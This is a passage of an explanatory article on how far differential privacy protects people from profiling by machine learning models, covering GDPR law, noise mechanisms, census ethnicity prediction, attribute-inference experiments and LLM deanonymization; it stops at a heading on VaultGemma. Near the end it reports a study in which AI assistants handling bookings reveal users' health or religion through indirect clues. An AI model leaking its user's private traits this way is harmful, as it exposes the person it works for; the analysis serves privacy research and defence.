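# Differential privacy as a defence against profiling in machine learning: guarantees, accuracy costs and limits of scale

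## What profiling is and what differential privacy promises

Profiling is the automated processing of data to infer or predict a particular person's traits, behaviour or circumstances. For example, a lender might score loan applicants, or a shop might predict what a customer will buy next. Both may use machine learning models, which learn patterns from many other people's records. Differential privacy (DP) is a mathematical limit on how much any one person's data can change what a computation releases, from a single count to a trained model. To meet the limit, whoever runs the computation caps each person's influence on the result and adds random noise. Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith introduced the definition in a 2006 conference paper, with a journal version published in 2017 as *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis*.

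### The legal definition of profiling

Article 4(4) of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines profiling as "any form of automated processing of personal data" that uses the data "to evaluate certain personal aspects relating to a natural person". This includes analysing or predicting a person's work performance, economic situation, health, preferences, interests, reliability, behaviour or movements. The UK kept the same wording. Its data protection regulator, the ICO, describes profiling more plainly in *What is automated individual decision-making and profiling?*, as analysing someone's personality, interests and habits to predict or decide something about them.

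When someone applies for credit online, software can combine their income, address and repayment history into a predicted chance of default and refuse anyone above a threshold. Making the prediction is profiling, and the GDPR has a separate rule for decisions based on it, such as the refusal. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the GDPR* explains that Article 22(1) gives people a right not to face decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. The regulation's own example is automatic refusal of online credit. The scoring can still be profiling if a loan officer reviews the score before the refusal. Out-Law reported that EU regulators take the definition to cover processing with some human involvement, as long as part of it is automated.

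Under recital 162 of the GDPR, *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), the output of statistical processing is aggregate data, not personal data, and is not used to support decisions about any particular person. A credit model fits this description only in part. Training it resembles statistics because the software reduces many records to general patterns, but the lender then applies those patterns to a named applicant. Differential privacy was developed for statistics, and most of the confusion about what it does against profiling stems from that.

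On 21 October 2026, EU member states agreed a negotiating position on amending the GDPR, announced in the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). The member states want to keep the existing definition of personal data, according to White in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. Three-way talks among the EU institutions come next.

### What a trained model can give away

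A model's parameters and answers depend on its training data, so they can contain information about individual records. Training-data leakage occurs when someone learns something about a person from a model because that person's data was in the training set.

The most limited attack, membership inference, reveals only whether a given record was in the training set. If the training set is the patient list of an HIV clinic, for example, that is enough to reveal a person's diagnosis. *A Comprehensive Guide to Differential Privacy* (Karmitsa, Airola and colleagues, 2025) traces these attacks from a 2008 demonstration on pooled DNA in genetic studies to later attacks on deep learning models. In attribute inference, the attacker already knows something about a person and uses the model to guess an unknown trait. Researchers did something similar on Facebook's advertising platform, where they defined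 very narrow target audiences, compared the reported reach of each, and could infer traits such as sexual orientation or a medical condition. In the most revealing attacks, the attacker recovers whole records. Researchers at the US Census Bureau rebuilt individual-level records from the published summary tables of the 2010 census, which led the Bureau to adopt differential privacy for later releases.

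The Facebook and census cases involved plain aggregates with no names attached, so neither deleting names nor publishing only totals gives much protection. *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy* (Dwork and Roth, 2014) gives an example. An attacker who knows that Mr X is in a medical database asks how many people in it have the sickle cell trait, then how many people not named X have it. Both questions cover a large group, but subtracting the second exact answer from the first reveals whether Mr X has the trait.

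### A survey with coin flips

Randomised response, an old survey technique for embarrassing questions, illustrates the basic idea of differential privacy. Suppose a survey asks people whether they evaded tax last year. Each respondent flips a coin in private. If it lands tails, they answer truthfully. If it lands heads, they flip again and answer "yes" for heads or "no" for tails. On average, half the respondents are instructed to tell the truth and another quarter give the true answer by chance, so each recorded answer is true with probability 3/4.

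An evader therefore says "yes" with probability 3/4 and an honest taxpayer with probability 1/4, a ratio of 3. The probabilities swap for "no", so the ratio is again 3. Epsilon (ε) is the natural logarithm of the largest such ratio, so this survey has ε = ln 3, or about 1.10. Dwork and colleagues show how to choose ε first and work out the probability from it. If each person gives the true answer with probability e^ε / (e^ε + 1), the ratio is exactly e^ε.

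Suppose a tax inspector thinks there is a 1% chance that a certain respondent is an evader, and then sees that person's "yes". Among 10,000 people under the same suspicion, about 100 are evaders, and 75 of them say "yes". The other 9,900 are honest, and 2,475 of them also say "yes". So 75 of the 2,550 "yes" answers come from evaders, which is 2.9%. A "no" would have lowered the suspicion to about 0.3%. However the inspector analyses the answer, it can raise the odds by at most a factor of e^ε, here from 1:99 to 3:99. The resulting suspicion also depends heavily on the initial one. With the same ε, a 50% suspicion can rise to 75%.

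The survey can still estimate the number of evaders. If 100 of 1,000 respondents are evaders, the expected number of "yes" answers is 300, with 75 from the evaders and 225 from everyone else. The analyst knows that the coins alone contribute 250 on average, subtracts that and doubles the remainder to get an estimate of 100, give or take about 27.

The 2.9% limit applies only to what an attacker learns from the respondent's own answer. General findings can change the attacker's suspicion much more. In an example from Dwork and colleagues, an attacker knows that Alice smokes. A study finds that smoking and lung disease go together, and the attacker concludes that Alice is at high risk. Differential privacy does not prevent this conclusion, because the attacker would have drawn it whether or not Alice took part in the study.

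### The definition

In its general form, a randomised computation M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every pair of neighbouring datasets x and x′ and every set S of possible outputs,

Pr[M(x) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(x′) ∈ S] + δ

The symbols mean the following.

- M, often called the mechanism, is the entire procedure from data to release. It could be the coin-flip survey, a noisy count, or a training run that ends in a set of model weights.
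- x and x′ are two datasets that differ in one unit of data and agree on everything else. What counts as a unit (one record, or everything one user contributed) is a choice, and a guarantee means little until someone states it.
- S is any collection of outputs an attacker might look for, such as "the count is above 130" or "the model is unusually confident on Alice's record". The symbol ∈ means "falls in".
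- Pr is probability over the random choices inside M. The data are fixed; only the noise is random.
- e^ε is the largest factor by which the probability of S may differ between the two datasets, apart from δ. The constant e is about 2.718. At ε = 0.1 the factor is 1.1, at ε = 1 it is 2.7, and at ε = 10 it is about 22,000.
- δ (delta) is a small allowance on top of that factor. With δ = 0 the guarantee goes by the name of pure differential privacy, and the coin-flip survey satisfies it.

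Either dataset can be x, so the inequality limits the ratio in both directions. It also holds against any attacker, including one who knows every other record in the dataset, has unlimited computing power, or obtains another database ten years later.

A deterministic computation cannot be differentially private unless it gives the same output for every input. If some output is certain on x and impossible on x′, no finite ε can bound the ratio of the two probabilities. The guarantee also applies to the procedure rather than to what it produces. Nobody can tell from a file of model weights whether the training was differentially private, because that depends on all the other weights the same training run might have produced.

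The definition of "neighbouring" datasets also varies. Karmitsa and colleagues list three conventions: add or remove a record, replace one record with another, or set one record to a default value. Replacing a record amounts to removing one and adding another, so a mechanism with a given ε under the add-or-remove convention may have up to 2ε under replacement. Two published guarantees with the same ε can therefore differ in strength by up to a factor of two.

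*Differential Privacy in Machine Learning* (Aguilera-Martínez and Berzal, 2025) describes δ as the probability that the guarantee fails, which is a sensible worst-case reading. With the usual noise mechanisms a failure is mild, because the ratio only somewhat exceeds e^ε, but the definition also allows much more harmful procedures. For example, a program that publishes each person's complete record with probability δ satisfies the inequality with ε = 0, which looks perfect. With a million people and δ of one in a million, it exposes one person per run on average. Dwork and colleagues discuss a mechanism of this kind and reject the "lottery" thinking behind it. For this reason, δ should be far smaller than 1/n, where n is the number of people in the data.

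### Sensitivity and noise

Coin flips suit yes/no answers. For numbers, the standard method is to compute the true result and add noise, and the amount of noise depends on how far one person could have moved the result. That distance is the sensitivity of the query f:

Δf = max |f(x) − f(x′)|, taken over all neighbouring x and x′

The sensitivity of a count is 1, because adding or removing one person changes the count by at most one. The sensitivity of a sum of incomes has no limit, because one person's income could change the total by any amount. If the analyst first caps every income at 100,000, the sensitivity becomes 100,000. Training a model under DP also depends on capping values before adding noise.

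The Laplace mechanism releases f(x) plus a random number from the Laplace distribution, a symmetric, sharply peaked curve whose height at distance |y| from the centre is proportional to e^(−|y|/b). The scale b is Δf/ε. The mechanism is ε-differentially private because moving the centre of the curve by Δf changes its height at any point by a factor of at most e^(Δf/b), which is e^ε.

Suppose that 130 people in the database, including Mr X, have the sickle cell trait. The curator sets ε = 0.5 for each query, so b = 2. The first answer is 130 plus noise with a standard deviation of about 2.8, and 95% of the time it is within 6 of the truth. The second answer is 129 plus fresh noise. When the attacker subtracts the two, the difference of 1 that previously revealed Mr X's trait is obscured by noise with a standard deviation of 4. An error of 6 in 130 matters little to an epidemiologist, and it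 would matter even less in a larger database. The noise depends on Δf and ε, not on the number of people, so a count of 130,000 would also usually be within 6 of the truth.

The Gaussian mechanism uses the normal distribution instead and needs δ above zero. Aguilera-Martínez and Berzal give the usual formula for the variance of the noise:

σ² = 2 ln(1.25/δ) · (Δf)² / ε²

The standard proof of this formula covers ε below 1. With the same count, ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.00001, σ is about 9.7, more than three times the standard deviation of the Laplace noise. Gaussian noise is therefore a poor choice for a single number, but it works better for a long list of numbers because its sensitivity is measured differently. Laplace noise is scaled to the sum of all the changes one person can cause, while Gaussian noise is scaled to their Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of their squares. Suppose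 the curator releases counts for 100 yes/no questions and one person could change every count by 1. The sum is 100 and the length is 10. At the same ε and δ, the noise on each count has a standard deviation of about 283 with Laplace noise and 97 with Gaussian noise. A model's gradient, the list of adjustments that one training step makes to its parameters, can contain billions of numbers, which is why DP-SGD, the standard algorithm for private training, adds Gaussian noise.

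These proofs assume exact real numbers, which computers can only approximate. Aguilera-Martínez and Berzal point to a known flaw in many implementations. Textbook Laplace sampling in ordinary floating-point arithmetic leaves gaps in the values it can produce, and an attacker can exploit these gaps to break the guarantee within a few queries. A well-tested library is therefore safer than homemade code.

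Dwork and Roth stress that differential privacy is a definition, not an algorithm, and that many algorithms can meet the same ε on the same task but differ greatly in accuracy.

### What follows for a released model

Privacy losses add up, a property called composition. If one computation is ε₁-differentially private and a second, on the same people, is ε₂-differentially private, the two results together have a guarantee of ε₁ + ε₂, and the δs add as well. Mr X's curator answered two questions at ε = 0.5 each, so the combined ε is 1. Composition holds even when the attacker chooses each question after seeing the previous answers. It also holds across organisations that don't coordinate. In an example from Dwork and colleagues, two hospitals with overlapping patients each publish an ε-private analysis, and a patient of both has a guarantee of 2ε.

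Because of composition, the ε of one training run rarely captures a model's total privacy loss. A company that retrains every month on the same customers' data, at ε = 1 each time, reaches a total of 12 after a year under simple addition. Each step within a training run is also a noisy release, and there may be thousands of steps. Simple addition would make most training impractical, so practitioners use privacy accounting, which gives tighter bounds on the total. The total still only grows, so the curator fixes a limit in advance, called the privacy budget, and stops answering when it runs out.

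A differentially private output keeps its guarantee under post-processing, which means any computation that does not go back to the original data. Once a company has trained a model under DP, it can publish the weights, compress them or answer any number of queries with them without increasing ε for the people in the training set. Attackers can combine the model with voter rolls or leaked databases and still gain no more from any one training record than ε and δ allow. But if engineers later fine-tune the model on the same customers' records, that is a new computation with its own privacy loss. If they connect the model to a live customer database so that it can look up records while answering, the training guarantee does not cover information from those lookups.

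Pure ε-differential privacy for one unit of data also gives a guarantee of kε for any group of k units, a property called group privacy. This is because the k units can be changed one at a time, and each change alters the probability of any output by at most a factor of e^ε. A family of four in a dataset with ε = 0.1 has a joint guarantee of 0.4, which is still strong. It is a bigger problem when one person supplied many units. If the guarantee covers single messages and somebody wrote 50 of them, that person's guarantee is 50ε. An ε of 0.1 per message then becomes 5, and the factor e^ε rises from about 1.1 to about 148.

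When δ is above zero, the guarantee weakens faster, because each additional record multiplies the accumulated δ by e^ε and then adds another δ. At ε = 1 and k = 10, the group's ε is 10 and its δ is about 12,800 times the original, so a δ of one in a million becomes more than 1%. If a model's guarantee covers single records, the people who contributed the most records may therefore have almost no guaranteed protection.

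### Who adds the noise

The coin-flip survey uses the local model of differential privacy, in which each respondent randomises the answer before anyone else sees it. On a phone, the device adds noise to the data before sending them. The noisy count uses the central model, in which people hand over their true data and a trusted collector adds noise to what it releases. *Threat Models for Differential Privacy*, a post from the US standards institute NIST, points out that the central model's guarantee covers only the output, so anyone who hacks the server, or works there with bad intentions, can see everything. In the local model a thief would find only randomised answers and people don't have to trust the collector, which is why Google chose it for its RAPPOR system and Apple for its own data collection. The local model is less accurate because everybody's noise adds up: at ε = ln 3, the survey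 of 1,000 people was off by about 27, while a trusted collector with the same ε would be off by about 1.3. NIST notes that Apple's emoji statistics are useful only for the most popular emojis, and that machine learning typically does not use the local model. In some intermediate designs, partly trusted intermediaries shuffle the answers, and in others the parties compute on data that stay encrypted. A claim that a product "uses differential privacy" does not specify which of these arrangements it uses, and so whether the company itself can read the raw data.

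## Which kinds of profiling differential privacy can stop

Most profiling does not need the profiled person's data in the training set. A lender's credit model, for example, can score an applicant the lender has never dealt with. Predicting someone's traits from patterns learned on other people is called statistical inference about a person. Differential privacy is designed to allow it, because people train models to find such patterns. It bounds only training-data leakage, which depends on the person's own record.

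### The smoking example in numbers

Suppose Alice, the smoker in the example from Dwork and colleagues, is one of 2,000 smokers in a medical study, and 300 of them develop lung disease, a rate of 15%. An insurer who knows that Alice smokes now puts her risk at 15%. Without her in the study, the rate would have been 14.96% if she was one of the 300 and 15.01% if she wasn't. The insurer would charge her the same premium whether or not she took part.

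Suppose the researchers add Laplace noise to the count of 300 at ε = 1. The noise has a standard deviation of about 1.4 people, which shifts the published rate by roughly 0.07 percentage points. This is enough to protect Alice's diagnosis, even from an insurer who knows the diagnoses of the other 1,999 smokers and subtracts them from the count, but it barely changes the insurer's estimate of the risk for smokers. With 200,000 smokers in the study, the noise would shift the rate by only a hundredth as much, so a bigger dataset gives the insurer a better estimate at the same ε.

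An attacker's accuracy about Alice therefore consists of the accuracy they would reach from a release computed without her data, plus whatever her data add. The guarantee limits only what her data add and does not limit what the attacker can learn from other people's data. A quick test for a profiling threat is whether the attacker would have reached the same conclusion if the person had withheld her data. If so, differential privacy will not help her.

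### Predicting ethnicity from noisy census data

Researchers tested this distinction on real people during a dispute over the US census. For the 2020 census, the Census Bureau replaced its older privacy method, swapping some records between areas, with a system based on differential privacy. In April 2021 it published demonstration data made by applying the new system to the 2010 census. *The Impact of the U.S. Census Disclosure Avoidance System on Redistricting* (Kenny, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) mainly studied how the added noise would affect electoral maps, but also checked whether it made people's ethnicity harder to predict.

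They used a standard method called Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, which combines a person's name with the ethnic mix of their census block, the smallest area the census reports on. For each ethnic group, the method multiplies two numbers:

Pr(ethnicity | surname, block) ∝ Pr(surname | ethnicity) × Pr(ethnicity | block)

Suppose 0.4% of Black residents and 0.1% of white residents have a certain surname, and a block is 30% Black and 70% white. Multiplying each group's surname rate by its share of the block gives 0.12% and 0.07%, so the method gives a 63% chance that a person with that surname on that block is Black. If noise changes the block's Black share from 30% to 28%, the chance falls to 61% and the prediction stays the same. The prediction would change only if the published Black share dropped below 20%.

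Kenny and colleagues applied the method to about 5.8 million registered voters in North Carolina, where the voter file records each voter's self-reported race. They kept the name statistics fixed and changed the source of the block data. The table gives the share of voters the method put in the wrong group.

| Source of block data | Surname | Surname and first name | Surname, first and middle name |
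|---|---|---|---|
| Published 2010 census | 15.1% | 12.1% | 10.0% |
| Noisy data, ε = 4.5 | 15.6% | 12.5% | 10.3% |
| Noisy data, ε = 12.2 | 15.1% | 12.0% | 9.9% |
| Noisy data, ε = 19.61 (final settings) | 15.5% | 12.4% | 10.2% |

About 70% of these voters are white, so always guessing "white" would be wrong for about 30%. The method halves that error, and the noise barely changes the result. The final settings did slightly worse than ε = 12.2 despite a larger ε, probably because the Bureau had also changed the processing that follows the noise. That change made the counts more accurate for larger areas but less accurate for single blocks.

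These are large values of ε. At 19.61, the factor e^ε is about 330 million. But even at 4.5, where the factor is 90, the error rose by only half a percentage point. Much heavier noise would blur the counts for single blocks, which can hold only a few dozen people, but an attacker could then switch to counts for larger areas.

Good overall accuracy can hide local shifts. Kenny and colleagues also predicted the ethnicity of 58,253 voters in New York's East Ramapo school district, the subject of a recent voting rights case. With the noisy data at ε = 12.2, the method labelled more voters as white, especially on blocks where Black or Hispanic voters were the majority. The researchers then simulated 10,000 ways to divide the district into wards. In 6,774 of these plans, the 2010 data showed two wards with a Black and Hispanic majority. The noisy data showed only one such ward in 56% of those 6,774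 plans, and none in another 2%. The noise made some of the profiles wrong in a consistent direction, but it did not stop anyone from profiling these voters.

### Whether prediction violates privacy

An early version of the study argued that the noisy data might not provide "universal privacy protection". Ten specialists in differential privacy and cryptography replied in June 2021. Their paper, *Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation* (Bun, Desfontaines, Dwork and colleagues, 2021), says the study confuses learning that smoking causes cancer with learning patients' medical details. It gives the example of Mr S, a 40-year-old smoker. Scientists established his elevated cancer risk before he was born, so they cannot have violated his privacy by doing so. In the census study, name and address correspond to smoking, and ethnicity to cancer risk. A voter who moves across the country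 or changes her name gets a different prediction, so Bun and colleagues conclude that the prediction concerns a relationship between names, places and ethnicity rather than the voter herself. They see the unchanged accuracy as good news because it means the noisy census is still fit for statistical work.

In the August 2021 version, Kenny and colleagues accept that accurate prediction "does not necessarily constitute a violation of differential privacy". They still want the Bureau to consider the finding when weighing the benefits of noise against its drawbacks, because race is perhaps the most sensitive information the census collects. The Bureau had justified the new system partly by citing an experiment that combined reconstructed census records with commercial databases and revealed the race of 17% of respondents. A surname and an address are enough to predict race correctly for about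 85% of voters, without any leak.

That comparison makes the noise look less useful than it is. The prediction works well for people who resemble their neighbours and others with their surname. Using surnames and the 2010 data, it put 29% of Black voters and 36% of Asian voters in the wrong racial group. A leaked census answer would reveal these people's correct group, and differential privacy protects them from that.

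The philosopher Rainer Mühlhoff argues that such predictions can violate privacy. In *Predictive privacy* (2023), he defines a violation as predicting personal information about a person or group without their knowledge or against their will, in a way that could lead to unequal treatment. He also uses the smoking example, but as an argument against the view that these predictions are harmless. Statistics can show that smoking and cancer are correlated in a population, but treating Alice as a likely cancer patient means making an uncertain guess about one person. He calls this step from population to individual the "prediction gap". Because the harm lies in how others treat Alice, even an incorrect prediction can violate her predictive privacy.

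His main example is Facebook. A small percentage of its more than two billion users state their sexual orientation on their profiles, which still gives the company several million examples. It could train a model on them to predict orientation from "likes" and then apply it to everyone else, including users who deliberately left the field blank. Training with differential privacy would protect the users who stated their orientation, but the model would still predict the orientation of those who didn't.

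In a blog post, *How machine learning methods that claim to protect privacy fuel discrimination*, Mühlhoff goes further and calls predictive privacy and differential privacy "antagonists". He argues that a promise of rigorous anonymity makes people more willing to share sensitive data, which companies then use to train models that sort and discriminate. He also suspects that industry promotes differential privacy for this reason. The post gives no evidence about users' behaviour or companies' motives. The claim about users is still plausible, and anyone who runs a consent screen should take it seriously. But companies don't need differential privacy to build such models. One of Mühlhoff's examples is a US supermarket chain that identified pregnant customers from loyalty-card purchases in 2011, years before companies began to advertise differential privacy.

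Both sides accept that differential privacy leaves predictions intact, and that a model trained on some people works on others who contributed no data. They disagree about what privacy should cover, because Bun and colleagues want to protect the answers people give, while Mühlhoff also wants to protect people from being sorted according to guesses about them.

Bun and colleagues are right that the noisy census did not leak anyone's answers. Their argument that the prediction isn't about the individual is weaker. A credit score also changes when an applicant moves house, and the lender still refuses a loan to a particular person because of it. Mühlhoff's concept captures that harm, but it covers wrong guesses as well as right ones, so it is closer to a rule against discrimination than to a rule about secrets. Someone could accept his account of the harm and still not call it a privacy violation.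 Differential privacy does not address the harm whatever it is called, so the label matters little to a person choosing a safeguard.

### Attackers with and without the model

The smoking example is easy partly because most people already know that smoking is linked to cancer. A hospital's model may contain patterns unknown outside the hospital, and releasing it could let strangers make predictions they could not make before. Jayaraman and Evans (2022), in *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?*, measured the size of this effect.

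Attribute inference resembles imputation, a statistical method for filling gaps in a survey using patterns in the complete records. An attacker who does no better than imputation has learned nothing from the model. Jayaraman and Evans found that earlier papers on attribute inference had not made this comparison. When they reran the published attacks, several did worse than always guessing the most common value.

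For their own tests, they built a dataset of 925,128 patient records from 441 Texas hospitals. They trained a small neural network on 50,000 of the records to predict which of 100 surgical procedures a patient had. The attacker then received 10,000 of the training records with the ethnicity removed and had to pick the 100 patients most likely to be Hispanic. About 28% of the patients are Hispanic, so random picks would be right about 28% of the time.

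Jayaraman and Evans compared attackers with three levels of access. One had no access to the model and relied on imputation learned from a separate sample of complete patient records. A "black-box" attacker had the same sample and could also query the model. A "white-box" attacker had the sample and the model's weights. It ran the sample through the network, found the ten neurons whose activity correlated most strongly with Hispanic ethnicity, and used them as a detector. Jayaraman and Evans then repeated the white-box attack on a model trained with differential privacy at ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001. The table shows the share of correct picks, with margins of error of up to nine percentage points.

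| Attacker | 5,000 sample records | 500 sample records | 50 sample records |
|---|---|---|---|
| No model (imputation) | 62% | 39% | 24% |
| Black-box access | 60% | 42% | 33% |
| White-box access | 64% | 51% | 50% |
| White-box access, model trained at ε = 1 | 62% | 57% | 52% |

With 5,000 sample records, the attacker gained nothing from the model. The white-box attack did better than imputation when the attacker had few records. With 50, imputation did worse than random picks, while the white-box attack was right half the time. The pattern was stronger in a second dataset, drawn from US census surveys, in which the attackers looked for Asian respondents, who made up 6% of the records. With 500 sample records, imputation was right 25% of the time and the white-box attack 85%.

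Training with differential privacy made no measurable difference to how well the white-box attack worked on the hospital model, and on the census data the attack tended to work slightly better. Private training also cut the hospital model's accuracy on new patients from 46% to 30%, while the census model's accuracy stayed at 86%.

The privacy guarantee held. Without differential privacy, the hospital model was right for 61% of its training records and 46% of new ones, and private training brought both figures down to 30%. The neuron-based attack on the private model was right 49% of the time for patients in the training set and 48% for patients outside it. Staying out of the training set did not protect a patient, because the attack relied on what the model had learned about Texas patients in general.

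Jayaraman and Evans also checked this by retraining the model without the Hispanic patients whom the white-box attack had identified and imputation had missed, about 39 per run. On average, 23 of them were still exposed, and 11 other patients had become exposed.

"Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?" finds that black-box attacks mostly are. White-box attacks also reveal general patterns rather than individual records, but they can reveal patterns the attacker didn't already have. This suggests a middle position in the dispute over the census. If the patterns are already public, as with smoking, releasing a model adds no risk of this kind. If only the hospital knows them, the release newly allows outsiders to profile people, including people who were never patients there. Jayaraman and Evans think this counts as a privacy risk, and note that someone harmed by an inference doesn't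 care how it was made.

The experiments cover two datasets, one small type of network and a single ε, so they don't rule out some benefit at stricter settings. Capano, Böhler and Weggenmann (2026), in *SoK*, a review of private collaborative learning, likewise conclude that differential privacy "does not directly mitigate" white-box attribute inference, though an ε below 1 may help to some extent. The findings they summarise closely match those of Jayaraman and Evans, so the review is better read as agreement than as independent confirmation. A given ε also sets numerical limits on how much an attacker can learn about an attribute, which matter when choosing the budget. Capano and colleagues point to encryption as a more direct remedy for the white-box attack, because it keeps the attacker from seeing the weights and internal signals.

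### Language models that profile people from their writing

Large language models, which learn general patterns from huge amounts of text, have removed the need for a dataset and a model built specifically for profiling. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a Reddit user who complains about always getting stuck at a junction "waiting for a hook turn". GPT-4, a leading model at the time, guessed that the writer lived in Melbourne, because drivers there use this unusual manoeuvre.

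The researchers collected 5,814 comments from 520 Reddit profiles, labelled the profiles by hand, and asked nine language models to infer eight attributes, among them age, sex, income, occupation and place of birth. The best model's first guess matched the researchers' label about 85% of the time, and one of its top three guesses matched about 95% of the time. These figures measure how well a model can replace a human profiler, not how often its guesses are true. The model cost a hundredth as much as human labellers and took 1/240 of the time. Commercial tools that strip personal details from text did not prevent the inferences, because the models could still use dialect and context.

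Staab and colleagues contrast this inference with memorisation, in which a model repeats text from its training data. Memorisation threatens only people whose text is in the training data, and training with differential privacy limits it. Inference works on any text that someone pastes into the model. Private training would not have protected the commuter, because the model learned about hook turns from many people's writing about Melbourne, and removing any one person's text would not erase that knowledge.

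The position paper *Privacy Is Not Just Memorization!* (2025) reports that only 5.8% of published work deals with the threat of inferring attributes indirectly, and that much of this work concerns older techniques.

*Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Paleka and colleagues, 2026) extends the threat from guessing people's traits to identifying them. Lermen and colleagues built a software agent that reads a summary of someone's posts, searches the web and tries to name the person. They tested it on 338 users of the forum Hacker News who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages, after removing the links and other direct identifiers. The agent named 226 of them (67%) correctly and 25 wrongly, and declined to name most of the rest. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4. Lermen and colleagues warn that people who publish a link to their real name are easier to find than most pseudonymous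 users, so 67% is too high an estimate for the average account. They also ran the agent on interview transcripts that Anthropic had redacted and published, and judged that it had identified 9 of the 125 scientists interviewed.

An AI assistant that writes on a person's behalf can also reveal private information about them. In *InferPriv*, Huang, Fu and colleagues (2026) gave assistants access to the stored personal details of invented users and asked them to handle routine messages such as hotel bookings. A second language model then read only the incoming message and the reply, and guessed the user's health, religion or finances. In one example, an assistant asks a hotel for a low-sugar breakfast and a fridge for medical supplies, which reveals the user's diabetes without mentioning it.

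When instructed to protect privacy, GPT-6.1-Sol, Sonnet-5.5 and Gemini-3.8-Flash named the sensitive trait in fewer than 1% of cases. The second model, which guessed the trait from their replies, still had it among its top three guesses for at least one of five replies in 16% to 25% of cases. Huang and colleagues calculated these figures by subtracting the rate at which it guessed correctly when the assistant had no sensitive information. The users were synthetic, so the rates for real people could differ. As with the Reddit comments, the information comes from text the model handles while in use, which a guarantee about its training data doesn't cover. Adding noise to that text is a separate technique with its own drawbacks.

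### Anonymous models and profiling in EU law

EU law also treats building a model and using it differently. The GDPR covers personal data but not anonymous data. On Mühlhoff's reading, it usually does not cover trained models either, because they are aggregates derived from many people, so companies can sell and circulate them with few restrictions. A company can also anonymise customer records soon after collecting them and keep them for training indefinitely. Under the interpretation he describes, it can even satisfy a customer's erasure request by anonymising the record.

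Differential privacy strengthens a company's case that its model is anonymous, because it quantifies how much the model can reveal about any one customer. The strength of that case depends on the ε, the δ and the privacy unit. A model trained without such protection may have memorised whole records, which makes anonymity much harder to argue. The European Data Protection Board's Opinion 28/2024 deals specifically with AI models and is more recent than Mühlhoff's article, so a company that relies on its model being anonymous should check its reasoning against that opinion.

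A lender that scores an applicant with a perfectly anonymous model is still profiling her, because it feeds her personal data into the model. This step creates the lender's obligations to her, regardless of the ε used in training.

Mühlhoff considers the protection at this stage too weak. Article 22 covers only fully automated decisions, so a company can avoid it by having a worker click to approve each result. He also cites the legal scholars Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt, who call inferences "economy class" personal data because people have weaker rights to see, correct or delete them. By contrast, California's Consumer Privacy Act, in force since 2020, explicitly counts inferences drawn to build a consumer profile as personal information. Mühlhoff wants the law to apply earlier, when companies build predictive models, and to let affected groups collectively exercise the rights that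 the GDPR now gives individuals.

### Protecting facts about a whole dataset

A model can reveal facts about its training dataset as a whole without revealing anything about a particular person in it. *Fair Finetuning Mitigates Distribution Inference Attacks* (Naidu, 2026) describes a hospital that trains a model to predict the risk of sepsis. An insurer who can query the model compares its accuracy across age and race groups and works out whether the training patients came mostly from intensive care or from the emergency department. The insurer learns nothing about any one patient, but may use the answer to discriminate against the hospital's patients as a group.

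Differential privacy offers almost no protection against an attacker who wants to learn what proportion of the training data belongs to a particular group. Under group privacy, ε grows in proportion to the number of records that differ between two datasets. Suppose the attacker wants to know whether women make up 40% or 50% of a training set of 10,000 people. The two versions differ in 1,000 records, so a strong guarantee of ε = 0.1 for one record becomes ε = 100 for the difference between them, which is too weak to provide meaningful protection.

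Other definitions fill this gap. Pufferfish, which Kifer and Machanavajjhala proposed in 2012, generalises differential privacy by letting users choose which facts to protect, rather than always protecting one unit of data, and specify what the attacker may already believe. Attribute privacy, which Zhang, Ohrimenko and Cummings proposed in 2022, applies this idea to properties of a dataset, such as the proportion of people with a sensitive trait. Naidu notes that neither framework directly shows how accurately an attacker could guess such a property from a particular released model.

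Naidu's own defence uses fairness instead of noise. After ordinary training, the developer trains the model further on data with a different demographic make-up and penalises it for treating groups differently. The aim is "equalised odds", which means that the model has the same rate of correct positive predictions, and the same rate of false alarms, in every group. Naidu derives the bound

attacker's advantage ≤ Δ_EO × W

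where Δ_EO is the largest remaining difference between groups in either rate, and W, between 0 and 1, measures how much the demographic make-up differs between the two datasets the attacker is trying to tell apart. If the rates differ by at most 0.2 and W is 0.5, the advantage is at most 0.1. In tests on US income data, the gap that the attacker exploits fell from about 15% to under 4%. The proof, however, equates the attacker's advantage with a change in the model's overall rate of positive predictions. An attacker who uses other signals, such as the model's confidence on chosen inputs, might do better than the bound suggests.

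None of these methods would protect Alice from her insurer. Hiding the proportion of smokers in a study does not hide the link between smoking and disease. A Pufferfish user could declare the link itself secret, but a medical study that hid it would have no purpose.

### Profiling threats and what bounds them

In this table, "yes" means that ε and δ limit the threat for whichever privacy unit the guarantee covers.

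| Threat | Does differential privacy bound it? | What else is needed |
|---|---|---|
| An attacker works out that a person's record was in the training set | Yes | A small enough ε, and a unit that covers all of the person's data |
| An attacker recovers a person's record from a model or from published statistics | Yes | The same, plus protection for the raw data on the server |
| An attacker guesses a trait more accurately because the person's record was in the training set | Yes, but only the gain in accuracy due to that record | The same |
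| An attacker guesses a trait using general patterns found in a released model | No | Keeping the weights private or encrypted; not releasing models that contain non-public patterns |
| A company applies a model to a customer or applicant | No | Legal limits on profiling and automated decisions; rules against discrimination |
| Someone uses a language model to infer traits from a stranger's posts | No | Less public text, or text rewritten to remove clues; refusals by model providers |
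| An agent links a pseudonymous account to a real name | No | The same, plus limits on bulk collection of posts |
| A recipient infers a trait from messages an AI assistant wrote | No | Giving the assistant less sensitive data; testing replies for indirect clues |
| An attacker infers the make-up of the training set | Hardly, because the guarantee weakens with every record that differs | Attribute privacy or another Pufferfish definition; possibly fairness training |

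## Choosing the privacy unit and the budget

Because ε applies to one unit of data, anyone setting a budget has to choose the unit first. An ε of 2 is a fairly strong guarantee when the unit is everything a customer ever wrote, but it may give the same customer almost no protection when the unit is a single paragraph.

### What one unit means in VaultGemma

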